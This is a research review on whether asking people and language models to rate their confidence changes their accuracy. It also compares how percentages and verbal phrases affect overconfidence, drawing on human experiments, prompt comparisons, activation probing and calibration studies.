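Much of the evidence shows no change in accuracy. *Do Confidence Ratings Reactively Modify Children's Academic Assessment Performance?* followed elementary school children for three years and found that rating their confidence did not change their test results. Double and Birney's review lists null results for general-knowledge questions and for word puzzles, but those comparisons were between separate experiments and could have missed a small effect.

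Siedlecka, Litwin and Paulewicz (2026), in *No Evidence of Metacognitive Assessment Improving Metacognitive Regulation or Task Performance*, gave people a memory test in which they had to recognise words they had seen earlier. The researchers expected that assessing confidence would help people manage their time and use hints better, but found no convincing evidence that it affected performance.

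Some apparent benefits of rating confidence may come from practice. In *Metacognitive Practice Induces Conservative Response Biases*, people who practised giving confidence ratings became better at spotting a target in a later test of attention, but so did people who practised making only a single judgment. The researchers attributed both improvements to practice.

Other results do show an effect. *Metacognitive Reactivity and Temporal Perception* reports that confidence ratings changed how 35 people perceived the timing of signals to different senses, both when they judged which signal came first and when they judged whether the two were simultaneous. Double (2018), in *Reactivity to Confidence Ratings During Reasoning and Problem Solving*, found that people did better on a cognitive task when they rated their confidence before answering. Asking early is therefore not harmful in itself.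 A person who rates her chances before she starts can finish doing so and then turn to the problem, which the students with four buttons could not do.

Double's thesis also contains a meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of many experiments, of a different kind of rating, in which people predict whether they will remember pairs of words. Making these predictions improved memory for related pairs and made no difference for unrelated ones. This fits Double and Birney's view of when a rating helps, but the meta-analysis does not estimate how much a confidence rating changes an answer that someone has already worked out.

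### Which explanation fits

Greater caution is consistent with the results of experiments in which people could keep looking until they made a perceptual decision, then rated their confidence in it. Giving ratings made them slower and more accurate, and they needed more evidence before choosing. Caution is also consistent with older experiments, which Li and colleagues cite, in which ratings slowed people down without a detectable gain in accuracy. Extra evidence improves accuracy only slightly, so a small experiment could easily miss the gain.

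But caution can't explain why people did worse when they rated their confidence while deciding. If the students had only raised their thresholds, they would have become more accurate as well as slower, but their accuracy fell. In the diffusion model, slower and less accurate answers look more like the result of poorer evidence. But Double and Birney did not fit the model to their results, and the students must have spent some of the extra time reading the buttons.

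Double and Birney's account of competing cues explains this loss of accuracy better. If a student has already chosen an answer when she starts thinking about her own record and ability, those thoughts come too late to harm it, which would explain why the 4.5-second delay protected accuracy. The account would explain the results equally well if the four labels themselves distracted students, so the missing control matters here too.

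A recent finding complicates this account. Grogan and Vermeylen (2026) compared models of decision-making by how well the models reproduced both behaviour and brain recordings, and concluded that choices and confidence come from the same accumulation of sensory evidence. If so, people don't need separate information to feel confident or doubtful. They might still use other information when asked to rate that feeling on a scale, and competition would then begin with that request.

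The cue account is also hard to disprove. It allows ratings to improve or worsen judgment, so almost any result will fit unless researchers specify beforehand which information a question will bring to mind. Its prediction about timing is the easiest part to test, and the evidence has supported it well.

The idea that confidence ratings prime people's beliefs about their own ability best explains results on reasoning tests, where confident and unconfident people seem to react in opposite ways. Double and Birney point out that most people have some idea of how good they are at puzzles, but few have an opinion about their skill at comparing dots. That would explain why rating confidence after answering affects reasoning more than simple perception.

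The experiment with depressed patients only partly supports the priming explanation. The patients were less confident than the healthy participants and gained less from rating their confidence, although their ratings distinguished right from wrong answers just as well. But priming predicts that a confidence question should hurt unconfident people's performance, and the patients' performance did not get worse. Depression also affects attention and motivation, so low confidence may not be why the patients gained less.

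None of the three explanations accounts well for the effect of rating confidence when people can change their answers. In the experiments where participants gave a first and a final answer, those who rated their confidence in between changed their answers less often than those who did nothing in between. Their changes also corrected fewer mistakes. Siedlecka, Litwin and Paulewicz (2025), in *Reporting Confidence Reduces the Benefits of Response Revisions*, likewise found that confidence ratings made revisions less useful in both perceptual and memory tasks.

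These results count against caution as a general explanation, because people who have become more cautious should be more willing to reconsider. They may instead be reluctant to abandon an answer once they have said how sure they are of it. Or any task between the two answers may use up attention that they would otherwise spend checking the first one.

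## Whether asking for confidence changes a language model's answers

For people, the harm depended on whether they rated their confidence while deciding or afterwards. Timing works differently for a language model because each token it writes depends on all the text before it. A confidence request in the prompt could therefore affect the answer even if the model writes the number last. If the model writes the number first, the answer also depends on that number.

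Two studies compared models' answers with and without a request for confidence, and neither found a change in accuracy. One tested two strong recent models, and the other tested 30 smaller ones. The best evidence for an effect comes from a study of models' internal workings, which did not compare their answers.

### Crossword clues with and without the question

A cryptic crossword clue contains a definition and a piece of wordplay that lead to the same word. A solver who has found only the definition is guessing, but can be almost certain after finding the wordplay too. Confidence is therefore a useful sign of whether an answer is right, and Chatterjee's system relied on it, rejecting answers whose stated confidence was too low.

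In his full prompt, he asked the model for an explanation of the wordplay, a draft answer, a confidence score from 0 to 100 with a reason for it, and a final answer. He also told the model to change its answer if rating its confidence exposed a problem. He ran all 463 clues through this prompt, a prompt without the confidence score and reason, and a prompt that asked only for the answer. He used two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, for a total of 2,778 calls.

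The second prompt also left out the draft answer, so Chatterjee made another comparison, between that prompt and one from an earlier session that differed only in asking for confidence. The table shows this comparison beside two runs of an unchanged prompt.

| Model | Versions compared | Clues completed in both | Right only in the first | Right only in the second | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
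| Gemini | With confidence, then without | 311 | 2 | 1 | 98.7% |
| Gemini | Same prompt twice | 309 | 1 | 0 | 99.7% |
| Claude | With confidence, then without | 370 | 4 | 3 | 96.8% |
| Claude | Same prompt twice | 359 | 2 | 5 | 96.7% |

Without the confidence request, each model's accuracy was about 0.3 percentage points lower, or one clue. Compared with the full prompt run in the same session, accuracy without the request was the same for Gemini and 0.55 points lower for Claude. Gemini changed its answer on four clues when the request was removed and on one when the prompt was repeated unchanged, but these numbers are too small to show that the request had an effect.

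The margin of error is only one to two points because few answers to the clues changed between right and wrong. The test would have detected a loss like the three to eight points seen in students who rated their confidence while judging dots, but it might have missed a gain of one or two points, like those in people who rated their confidence afterwards.

The test also provides little evidence about hard questions. The models mostly ran out of time on the clues they couldn't solve, and those clues were left out of the comparison. As a result, with the full prompt, both models correctly answered more than 95% of the clues they completed, so asking for confidence could have lowered their accuracy a lot but could hardly have raised it.

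The results are noisier when the models weren't asked to explain their answers. Removing the request for confidence, leaving only the request for an answer, lowered Gemini's accuracy by 1.9 points and raised Claude's by 0.8, and both differences could be due to chance. Gemini gave the same answer with and without the confidence request on only 90% of the clues, but Chatterjee didn't run either prompt twice, so it is unknown how often its answers would have changed between runs of the same prompt.

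When the prompt dropped the explanation too, Gemini lost almost four points, which was clearly more than chance, and Claude lost 2.1 points, which could have been chance. Gemini also ran out of time on 11% of the clues instead of 20%. Chatterjee interprets this as a model searching until it finds an explanation that works if it has to explain the wordplay, whereas a model that only has to give a word will guess. Asking for a confidence score doesn't have the same effect. When the prompt kept the score and dropped the explanation, 90.1% of the answers Gemini gave were right, down from 98.5%, partly because it now guessed at clues it would otherwise have run out of time on.

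The full prompt, which asked for confidence, did lead to formatting errors. Chatterjee's program could read only replies in a strict format, and 12 of Claude's replies to this prompt did not follow it, mostly because of slips such as a missing bracket. Ten of the 12 contained the right answer. The prompt without confidence produced no such slips, but neither did the one that put the confidence score at the end, so the layout caused them. A developer who saw only the program's scores would have concluded that asking for confidence made Claude less accurate.

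### Thirty smaller models

Zhang and colleagues, who compared stated confidence with internal likelihood, ran a similar test on 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models answered multiple-choice questions from eight tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They gave the answer first, then a score from 0 to 10, with no reasoning. The researchers then repeated the tasks without asking for a score.

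They measured accuracy on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means getting everything right. If a question has *K* options, the formula is

normalised accuracy = (accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

They also recorded the average probability each model gave to the option it chose. They tried two wordings of the confidence request on the base models, which only continue text, and one on the instruction-tuned models.

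| Models | Normalised accuracy, with request | Without | Probability of chosen option, with request | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, first wording | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.569 | 0.617 |
| Base, second wording | 0.413 | 0.405 | 0.596 | 0.617 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.367 | 0.370 | 0.875 | 0.881 |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. When asked for confidence, the base models assigned slightly lower probabilities to their chosen options, by 0.02 to 0.05. This effect is real, but the confidence question may not have caused it. The results for the two wordings of the question differed by 0.027, more than the results for the second wording differed from those with no request. The sample prompts also show that removing the first wording's request removed a paragraph of instructions. Base models continue whatever text they are given, so any change to that text can shift their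 probabilities.

A shift of this size would rarely change an answer. If a model gives option B a probability of 0.62 and the request lowers it to 0.57, B is still the most likely option. The answer could change if B led another option by only 0.36 to 0.34, but average accuracy would stay the same if as many answers improved as got worse. Zhang and colleagues compared average accuracy but, unlike Chatterjee, did not report how often individual answers stayed the same.

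The researchers had also chosen their confidence prompts partly for accuracy. The prompts for base models included two solved examples, each with a made-up confidence score, and these scores affected both how well the models did the task and the confidence they stated. Scores that were close together but not identical worked best. The researchers tried many combinations on three of the tasks and picked ones that did well. Their result shows that a well-chosen confidence prompt does no measurable harm on average, but a developer who picks example scores carelessly may get worse results.

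### When the scores improve the final answer

Confidence scores can also help a model choose among several of its answers. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 replies to each question from gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and combined them using three voting methods. In the first, each reply got one vote. In the second, the model also rated itself very confident, moderately confident or uncertain, and the reply got three, two or one votes respectively. In the third, the model gave a confidence score from 0 to 10, and the reply got that many votes.

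Suppose nine of the 16 replies give the answer A with a confidence of 4 each, and seven give B with a confidence of 8 each. A wins the plain vote by nine to seven, but B wins the weighted vote by 56 to 36. Weighting helps if replies with higher scores are right more often, even when every score is far too high.

Accuracy was 73.1% with plain voting, 75.3% with the three phrases and 78.3% with the scores. The 5.2-point gain from plain voting to scores is larger than any loss in the direct tests, but it may not all come from weighting. The plain-voting prompt didn't ask for confidence, and asking for it could also have raised accuracy by improving gpt-4.1-nano's individual answers. Counting each reply from the scores version equally would separate the two effects, but Zhang and colleagues don't report that count. They present the test as a small illustration.

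Numbers may have worked better than phrases because they allow finer distinctions, but the two scales also differed in range. On the phrase scale, an uncertain reply had a third of the weight of a very confident one, while a reply scored 0 on the numeric scale had no weight.

### The case for interference inside the model

Miao and Ungar make the strongest case that answering and rating confidence interfere with each other. They found separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence in the activations of three small models.

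They first needed to know how likely a model was to get each question right, so they had it answer the question 50 times and took the share of right answers. They also recorded its activations at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything. Then they trained a linear probe, a formula that predicts the first from the second. If *a* is the share of right answers to a question and *h* is the list of activations, the probe finds a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* that make

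sum over questions of (a − w·h − b)² + λ|w|²

as small as possible. Here w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The left-hand part is the prediction error. The right-hand part penalises large weights, so that the probe doesn't simply memorise the training questions, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the further a question's activations lie along it, the likelier the model is to answer correctly.

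On new questions, the probe explained up to 55% of the variation in how often Qwen2.5-7B was right, although the prompt did not mention confidence. A second probe, trained on a prompt that asked only for confidence, explained up to 85% of the variation in the model's stated confidence.

Miao and Ungar compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer, or stage of processing. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and two directions picked at random in such a space are almost always close to being at right angles, so the confidence direction is about as unrelated to the accuracy direction as a random one would be.

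A single pair of directions could miss a connection between accuracy and confidence that involves other directions, so Miao and Ungar also found ten directions for each. The two sets were on average 76 to 80 degrees apart, compared with about 79 degrees for random sets. Deleting the ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with at least 96% of its predictive power. Deleting the ten confidence directions reduced the accuracy probe's predictive power by up to 28% in some layers, so the separation isn't complete.

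Next they used a simpler method to test whether the relation depends on the prompt. They averaged the activations for questions on which the model stated high confidence and subtracted the average for questions on which it stated low confidence. They did the same for questions it usually got right and those it usually got wrong, then measured the cosine similarity between the two differences.

The similarity rose to +0.26 in layer 21 when the prompt asked only for confidence. When the prompt also asked the model to solve the problem, the similarity was negative in every layer and reached −0.63 in layer 15, which means the questions that led to high confidence looked more like the ones the model gets wrong. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination".

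### What the angles do not show

Miao and Ungar measure the angle between directions in a model's activations. They don't compare how many problems the models solve with and without the confidence question, so their result doesn't conflict with the unchanged accuracy in the two direct tests. They mention that accuracy fell when they pushed the model's activations along the confidence direction while it was solving problems, but they give no figures. Altering activations is also a much more forceful intervention than adding a question to the prompt.

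They also infer from the angles that joint prompting makes confidence reports worse. They don't report calibration scores for numbers given with an answer and numbers given separately, which would have tested this claim.

The word "reasoning" is also too strong for this experiment. The joint prompt asked the model to rate its confidence first and then solve the problem, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Any interference at that point would come from being asked to do both tasks.

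A simpler explanation for part of the change could be that the two prompts ended differently. The confidence-only prompt ended with the word "Confidence:", so the model was about to write a number, while the joint prompt ended with instructions on how to set out the answer. The activations at those two points might differ even if the tasks didn't compete. A joint prompt that also ended with "Confidence:" would be a fairer comparison.

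The angles also come from one small model, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, while Chatterjee's models are far more capable and work through a problem before replying.

Miao and Ungar have better evidence that the confidence direction affects the stated number, because they changed the activations and measured the effect. Pushing the activations along this direction raised Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on maths problems from 65% to 99%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 23%. They used this to correct the stated confidence. For each question, the probe estimated the chance of a right answer, and they pushed the activations by the amount that would usually produce that number. The expected calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

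Much of that improvement comes from the probe, whose estimate a developer could show to users directly. The corrected confidence for each question was also averaged over 50 replies, and a single reply would be less reliable. But the method doesn't change the answers, because the model solves the problem in one run and rates its confidence in another.

### Before or after the answer

Asking for a rating separately avoids interference, but a rating made before the answer is based on less information. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the two cases for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Before the model writes its working, its confidence can only be the probability of solving this kind of question, P(correct | question). Afterwards, it can be the probability that this particular answer is right, P(correct | question, working, answer).

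If a model's confidence is accurate both before and after it attempts a problem, its confidence beforehand is the average of its confidence afterward over all the attempts it might make. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time, so the right confidence before it starts is 60%. Say 60% of its attempts go smoothly and are right 90% of the time, while the other 40% are muddled and are right 15% of the time. The average is still 60%, since 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6. But a model that rates its finished attempt can give 90% or 15%, which is far more informative to the reader.

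*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence models stated before and after answering, using 1,800 questions in each subject area. Confidence stated afterwards was better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones in nearly every comparison. The improvements were mostly modest and were largest in mathematics, where working through a problem can expose a mistake. These results show how accurately models report confidence, not whether asking for it changes their answers.

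These results don't contradict Miao and Ungar, whose joint prompt put the rating before the solution. A model that rates its confidence in a later step does one task at a time and can see the answer it is judging. Some evidence suggests that the rating depends on this later stage anyway. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence forms after its answer, and that the point in the text from which the model produces the answer has no causal role in that confidence.

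It is less clear whether the order affects accuracy. Chatterjee tried putting the confidence score between a draft and a final answer, right after a single answer at the top of the reply, and at the very end. Across these placements, the share of completed clues that the models got right, and with enough confidence for his system to accept, changed by less than 0.7 points. But neither he nor Zhang and colleagues put the score before any answer. Miao and Ungar did, but they didn't compare accuracy. A model that has just written "30%" might try harder or might give up, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

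Both of Chatterjee's models were reasoning models that worked through each clue in hidden thinking before replying, so they had probably settled on an answer before they reached any of the requested items. That would explain why the order of those items made no difference. But the models had read the confidence request before they started thinking, so it could still have made them more cautious, as it did people. If it did, the effect was too small to see in their answers.

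### Whether models act on the number

A confidence question could improve a model's decisions if the model used the number. Someone who realises she is only 30% sure may check her work or decline to answer. Chatterjee's full prompt invited the model to reconsider its answer in this way, and removing that invitation made no detectable difference.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gave models a stronger reason to use their confidence by letting them abstain and penalising wrong answers. As the penalty rose, the best policy was to abstain more often, but the models kept answering and their average scores fell below zero, especially on very hard questions. Adding a sentence that told the models to use their stated confidence to decide whether to abstain hardly changed their behaviour.

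Training can link a model's stated confidence to how it answers, which prompting alone doesn't do. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) describes models that researchers trained on examples labelled with confidence levels. When these models stated low confidence, they wrote longer solutions and checked their work more often, and nearly all of the answers they corrected involved an explicit check. They answered briefly when they stated high confidence. Nobody had trained them to check their work, but they had learned from many labelled examples, so this is not evidence that asking an ordinary model for its confidence has the same effect.

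## Whether numbers make people and models more overconfident than words

Even when asking for confidence doesn't change the answer, stating that confidence in numbers or in words may affect how misleading it is. People who answer in percentages look more overconfident than people who choose phrases such as "very likely", although part of that difference depends on how researchers convert the phrases into numbers. Language models are overconfident in both formats and use little of the precision that percentages allow.

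### Percentages against phrases

Friedman and colleagues gave 35 questions about world affairs to 208 national security officials on a US military education course and to 1,561 people online. Thirty questions had known answers, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014, and five asked for forecasts. The researchers randomly assigned each person to answer in percentages or with one of seven phrases: remote, very unlikely, unlikely, even chance, likely, very likely and almost certain. They collected 61,901 estimates.

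People who used percentages did worse: their average Brier score was 14% higher among the officials and 11% higher in the online group. Most participants seem to have taken the task seriously, since 98% of the officials and 81% of the online group did better than random guessing.

### Turning phrases into numbers

To score the phrases, Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100% into seven equal ranges, one for each phrase, so "very likely" covered roughly 71% to 86% and "almost certain" covered everything above that. For each question, they averaged the percentages that fell within a range. They gave that average both to the people who had chosen the matching phrase and to the people whose percentages fell within the range, so 88% and 97% counted as the same estimate. This stopped the greater spread of the percentages from affecting the comparison. The result therefore shows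 which parts of the scale people used, but it can't show whether exact percentages carry extra information.

The method assumes that people say "almost certain" whenever they are more than 86% sure, but many may save the phrase for stronger beliefs. Suppose two people each feel 90% sure of the same statements, and 60% of the statements are true. One writes 90%, which falls in the "almost certain" range and is scored as 93%, the middle of that range. The other says "very likely", which is scored as 79%. The first person's Brier score is 0.349 and the second's is 0.276, so the person who used words looks much better calibrated although their beliefs are identical.

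Friedman and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with other conversions. One came from Mosteller and Youtz's earlier review of what people usually mean by such phrases, which puts "very likely" at 85% and "almost certain" at 86%. With those values, the two people in the example score 0.308 and 0.303.

| How the researchers converted phrases | Extra error with percentages, officials | Extra error with percentages, online |
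|---|---|---|
| Average percentage within each phrase's range, for each question | 14% | 11% |
| Middle of each phrase's range | 11% | 10% |
| US intelligence guidance, with narrower ranges at the ends | 8% | 5% |
| What people usually mean by each phrase | 6% | 4% |

Changing the conversion can more than halve the gap, but the gap remains statistically significant in every row. Percentages probably made these people's reports somewhat worse, by closer to 5% than 14% if people used the phrases in the usual way. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that people may have looked better calibrated with phrases because they didn't use the phrases as the researchers intended.

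### Extreme estimates

Using percentages made people's estimates more extreme. The officials' estimates averaged 26 percentage points from 50% when they used percentages and 19 points when they used phrases. Online, the averages were 29 and 22 points.

These extreme estimates account for the whole gap in accuracy. Friedman and colleagues fitted a statistical model that let the cost of using percentages vary with distance from 50%. For the officials, the extra Brier penalty came to

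0.001 + 0.124 × distance from 50%

The penalty is close to zero at 50% and about 0.057 at 95%, which is a distance of 0.45 from 50%. So the format made almost no difference when people expressed moderate confidence, but strong claims were less reliable when people made them in percentages.

This could mean that writing a percentage makes people more confident. It could equally mean that people keep "almost certain" for their strongest beliefs but also write "90%" for weaker ones, so the beliefs they give percentages for would be wrong more often.

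The gap also came mostly from the people who scored worst. Without the bottom quarter of each sample, it fell from 14% to 5% among officials and from 11% to 3% among online participants. Among people who scored better than the median, the two formats did not differ significantly. Friedman and colleagues suggest that poor motivation may be the cause and that training or more effort would largely remove the gap.

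That comparison is biased in favor of percentages, however, because it selects people by a score that the format may have affected. If using percentages pushes some average forecasters below the median, the comparison excludes them, and the remaining percentage users are more skilled on average than the remaining phrase users. A fairer test would sort people by their scores on an earlier set of questions.

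### Why Friedman and colleagues still favour numbers

Friedman and colleagues favour numbers partly because they expect professional analysts, who have more training and more reason to be careful, to show less of the bias than the participants did. They point out that phrases have drawbacks too. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's list has 34 terms, and analysts and their readers have to memorise what each one means.

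In their other experiment, numbers made readers more cautious. Participants read about proposed operations, such as a hostage rescue in Syria, with the odds given in either phrases or percentages. In one group of 199 officials, average support for the rescue was 5.33 out of 7 with phrases and 4.52 with percentages, while support for waiting for more information was 3.14 with phrases and 4.11 with percentages. In the main sample of officials, support hardly differed overall between the two formats.

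Readers of the percentages may have been more cautious because their version described a riskier mission, not because it used numbers. It gave harm to civilians a 35% chance, while the version in phrases called it "unlikely". By Mosteller and Youtz's figures, people usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. Even so, the experiment gives no sign that percentages encourage recklessness.

### Two minutes of training

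*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports on about 63,000 estimates by 1,894 national security officials from more than forty countries. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to every question.

Friedman gave a random half of the officials in some groups a short briefing before the survey. It explained that earlier participants had been overconfident, showed a graph of their results, and pointed out that almost all of them would have scored better by being less certain. The officials spent an average of two minutes on the briefing. Their Brier scores averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who didn't see it.

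That improvement of about 6% is similar in size to the smaller estimates of the harm from percentages. Greater caution explained 91% of it, so the officials had mostly learned to state lower confidence rather than to know more. They still did worse than someone who always answers 50%. Each person took only one survey, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts.

Officials were also overconfident when they used words. Friedman also collected 13,480 estimates expressed as phrases. Statements that officials called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, and those they gave a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time. The overconfidence is clear without converting the phrases to numbers, because no reasonable reading of "almost certain" allows for being wrong a third of the time. Friedman concludes that the main findings don't depend on the format. But the surveys included a National War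 College group from 2015 that answered the same questions as the online respondents in the earlier study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

### Whether finer numbers carry information

Overconfident percentages can still distinguish stronger beliefs from weaker ones. In Friedman's data, statements that officials rated at 95% were true 62% of the time, compared with 57% for those they rated at 90%. Both ratings fall under "almost certain" on the seven-phrase scale, so using the phrase would have hidden the difference.

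The difference is small, though. If the two ratings were equally common and someone corrected each to its true rate, keeping them separate would improve the Brier score by only about 0.0006. Distinctions like this matter more when forecasters are skilled and make many forecasts. In 2018, Friedman and other colleagues found that forecasts from a geopolitical tournament became less accurate when rounded to the few levels that common phrases distinguish.

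The rounding evidence shows what happens when a number is changed after someone has given it, while the 2017 experiment shows what happens when people have to produce one. Percentages can therefore encourage poor forecasters to overstate their confidence and still preserve useful detail from good ones.

### Spreading probability over every outcome

Friedman also found that officials were too ready to believe whatever statement they were asked about. For example, half might estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and the other half the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two averages should add up to about 100%, but over 280 pairs of questions they added up to 110%. Friedman recommends considering several possibilities at once.

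One way to reduce overconfidence is to ask for more numbers. A person divides 100% among all the possible outcomes instead of making a single guess. Researchers call the result a belief distribution. Someone predicting a football team's score might put 20% on 13–18 points, 50% on 19–24 and 30% on 25–30. Haran, Moore and Morewedge reported in 2010 that this method greatly reduces overconfidence and sometimes eliminates it.

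Researchers compared two ways of obtaining a 90% confidence interval, a range that should contain the right answer nine times out of ten. Some people stated the range directly. For others, the researchers calculated it from a belief distribution, and the calculated ranges were wider and contained the right answer more often.

The task itself could have widened the intervals. Suppose a woman is sure that an answer lies between 51% and 80%. The form lists ten ranges, and she feels she ought to put something in each, so she gives 2% to each of the seven she considers impossible. That leaves 86% for the three she believes in, so a 90% interval has to extend beyond them, and she looks less overconfident even though her belief hasn't changed.

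Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, avoided this problem by measuring everyone's confidence the same way. In ten preregistered studies, people predicted the results of American sports games or the preferences of other participants, such as whether they preferred Thanksgiving to Christmas. The researchers randomly assigned some people to fill in a belief distribution. Everyone then rated their confidence in their best guess from 1 to 9 and gave the percentage chance that it was right or nearly right.

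Giving a belief distribution usually made people more confident. Nine studies had a control group that gave only a best guess. In five of them, people who gave distributions rated their chance of being right about four or five percentage points higher than the control group did. In three others the difference was two or three points, which could have been random variation, though the 1-to-9 ratings were significantly higher in two of those. The remaining study found no effect.

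These people were already overconfident. In one study of football scores, 38% of guesses came within five points of the result, but participants put the chance of this at 61% on average. Hu and Simmons's results are therefore evidence that people reported their confidence less accurately. People's guesses were no better, even when they filled in the distribution before guessing.

In most of the studies where they could check, Hu and Simmons also found the wider intervals that Haran and colleagues had reported. The same task that widened people's calculated intervals also made people more confident in their guesses. In two studies, some participants first marked which outcomes were possible and then filled in a distribution. More than 60% of them gave some probability to outcomes they had not marked as possible. This supports the suspicion that the intervals widen because of the form, rather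 than because people become less certain.

Thinking about other outcomes doesn't seem to raise confidence by itself. People who only marked the possible outcomes were about as confident as the control group, whereas those who then divided the probability among them became more confident. Most people put over half of their probability on the three ranges closest to their guess. Hu and Simmons suggest that seeing so much probability there convinces people that their guess was right.

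The studies have no group that described the outcomes in words, so they can't show that numbers increased overconfidence. Rating how surprising each outcome would be had no significant effect on confidence, but giving a second and third guess raised it on some measures, even without probabilities. The participants were ordinary people recruited online, and the effect shrank over successive predictions, so experienced forecasters might react differently. The studies do show that asking for more detailed probabilities doesn't reliably reduce overconfidence.

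### The few numbers that models use

Models asked for confidence from 0 to 100 rely on a handful of values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, gave six models questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stated 95% on 42% of questions and was right on 85% of those. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

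The models tend to give round numbers even when the scale's endpoints aren't round. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 0 to 73, 71% to 83% of replies were multiples of five, which make up only a fifth of that scale. On a scale from 3 to 38, one model gave a number well outside the range 21% of the time. A model that treated its confidence as a position between two endpoints should have adapted more easily to these scales.

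Shortening the scale from 0–100 to 0–20 may help slightly. Dai and Wang measured how well high confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using a statistic called meta-d′. It is the share of right answers given with high confidence minus the share of wrong answers given with high confidence, after each share is converted to standard deviations on a bell curve. All the models scored higher on the 0–20 scale than on 0–100, and lowest on 0–5. GPT-5.2 scored 1.92 on 0–20, 1.84 on 0–100 and 1.68 on 0–5.

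The gain is modest. A score of 1.84 could mean that 82% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones received high confidence, while a score of 1.92 could mean 83% and 17%. The shortest scale's poor result may be partly due to the scoring, because Dai and Wang counted confidence as high only above 90% or 95% of the scale's maximum. On a scale of 0 to 5, even a 4 counted as low. Accuracy on the questions was about the same on all the scales, so the choice of scale affected the reported confidence but not the answers.

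Irrelevant text can push even more replies to the top of the scale. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) stopped the model Qwen3-32B near the end of its reasoning on mathematics problems and asked how confident it was. It gave the highest score 62% of the time. When they put a long passage of Shakespeare before the problem and kept the reasoning identical, it gave the highest score 90% of the time.

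### What the digits leave out

Clustering matters most to someone who uses confidence to decide which answers to check. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B classify film reviews as positive or negative. The model gave only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its replies gave exactly 95%.

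A user who set aside the 23.6% of reviews with the lowest confidence to check by hand could reach 97.9% accuracy on the rest. Reaching 98% would require setting aside 39.7%, because no confidence cut-off lies between the two.

The model's output probabilities contain finer distinctions than the number it writes. When it writes "95", it has also given some probability to other digits. Merdjanovska and colleagues used these to calculate a weighted average:

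confidence = sum of 10d × P(tens digit is d) + sum of d × P(units digit is d)

Here *d* runs from 0 to 9. Suppose the model gives the tens digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the units digit an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0. It will most likely write 95, but the weighted confidence is 87 + 4 = 91. A higher probability on the 9 would have raised the result, so two replies of "95" can now have different scores. The formula treats the digits as independent, which they are not, but the tens digit affects the total far more than the units digit does.

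On the film reviews, weighting turned eight distinct confidence values into 630, and the user could reach 98% accuracy on the remaining reviews after setting aside 28.1% of them. Over four datasets, the average accuracy across all possible cut-offs rose from 71.3% to 73.6%. AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and expected calibration error hardly changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. The digits' probabilities help break ties between answers, but they don't correct the model's overconfidence.

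Clustering can also mislead researchers who compare methods. Some draw a sloping line between the available cut-offs, which gives a method credit for cut-offs it doesn't offer. Counting how often four sampled answers agree ranked first among five methods with sloping lines, but last when Merdjanovska and colleagues used only the cut-offs that existed.

### Percentages against categories in models

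Models can also choose from a list of phrases. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares percentages with seven levels from "very low" to "very high" in six open models. The models rated their confidence in all four options of each multiple-choice question, including the three wrong ones. In the ordinary chat format, phrases had better (lower) Brier scores in five of the six models, with averages of about 0.43 for phrases and 0.55 for percentages. Both averages are very poor, because stating 25% for every option would score 0.19.

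The advantage of phrases again depends on how the researchers converted them to numbers. They spaced the levels evenly from 0 to 1, so "high" became 0.83. Rating a wrong option "high" therefore carries a penalty of 0.69, while rating it 95% carries a penalty of 0.90, though nobody knows whether the two ratings reflect different levels of confidence. The even spacing doesn't always favour phrases, because "very high" became 1, which carries a larger penalty than 95% when the option is wrong.

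Other researchers convert phrases differently. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a table in which "almost certain" means 95% and "likely" means 70%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* prints a probability range beside each of ten phrases in the prompt, such as 0.9 to 1.0 for "almost certain". Printing the ranges removes the need to guess what each phrase means, but the model is then choosing among labelled number ranges, so such a prompt can't be used to test whether words work better than numbers.

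Changing the format also means rewording the request, which can itself affect the result. *Calibration Is Not Enough* reports that rewording the confidence request changed stated confidence more than rewording the request for the answer did. A fair comparison would try several wordings of each format and check that results differ more between formats than between wordings of the same format.

The six models' confidence in an answer also rose more with phrases than with percentages when they saw the answer as their own rather than the user's, by an average of 27 percentage points compared with 18. When Zhang and colleagues used confidence to weight a small model's votes, numeric scores gave better final answers than three phrases did.

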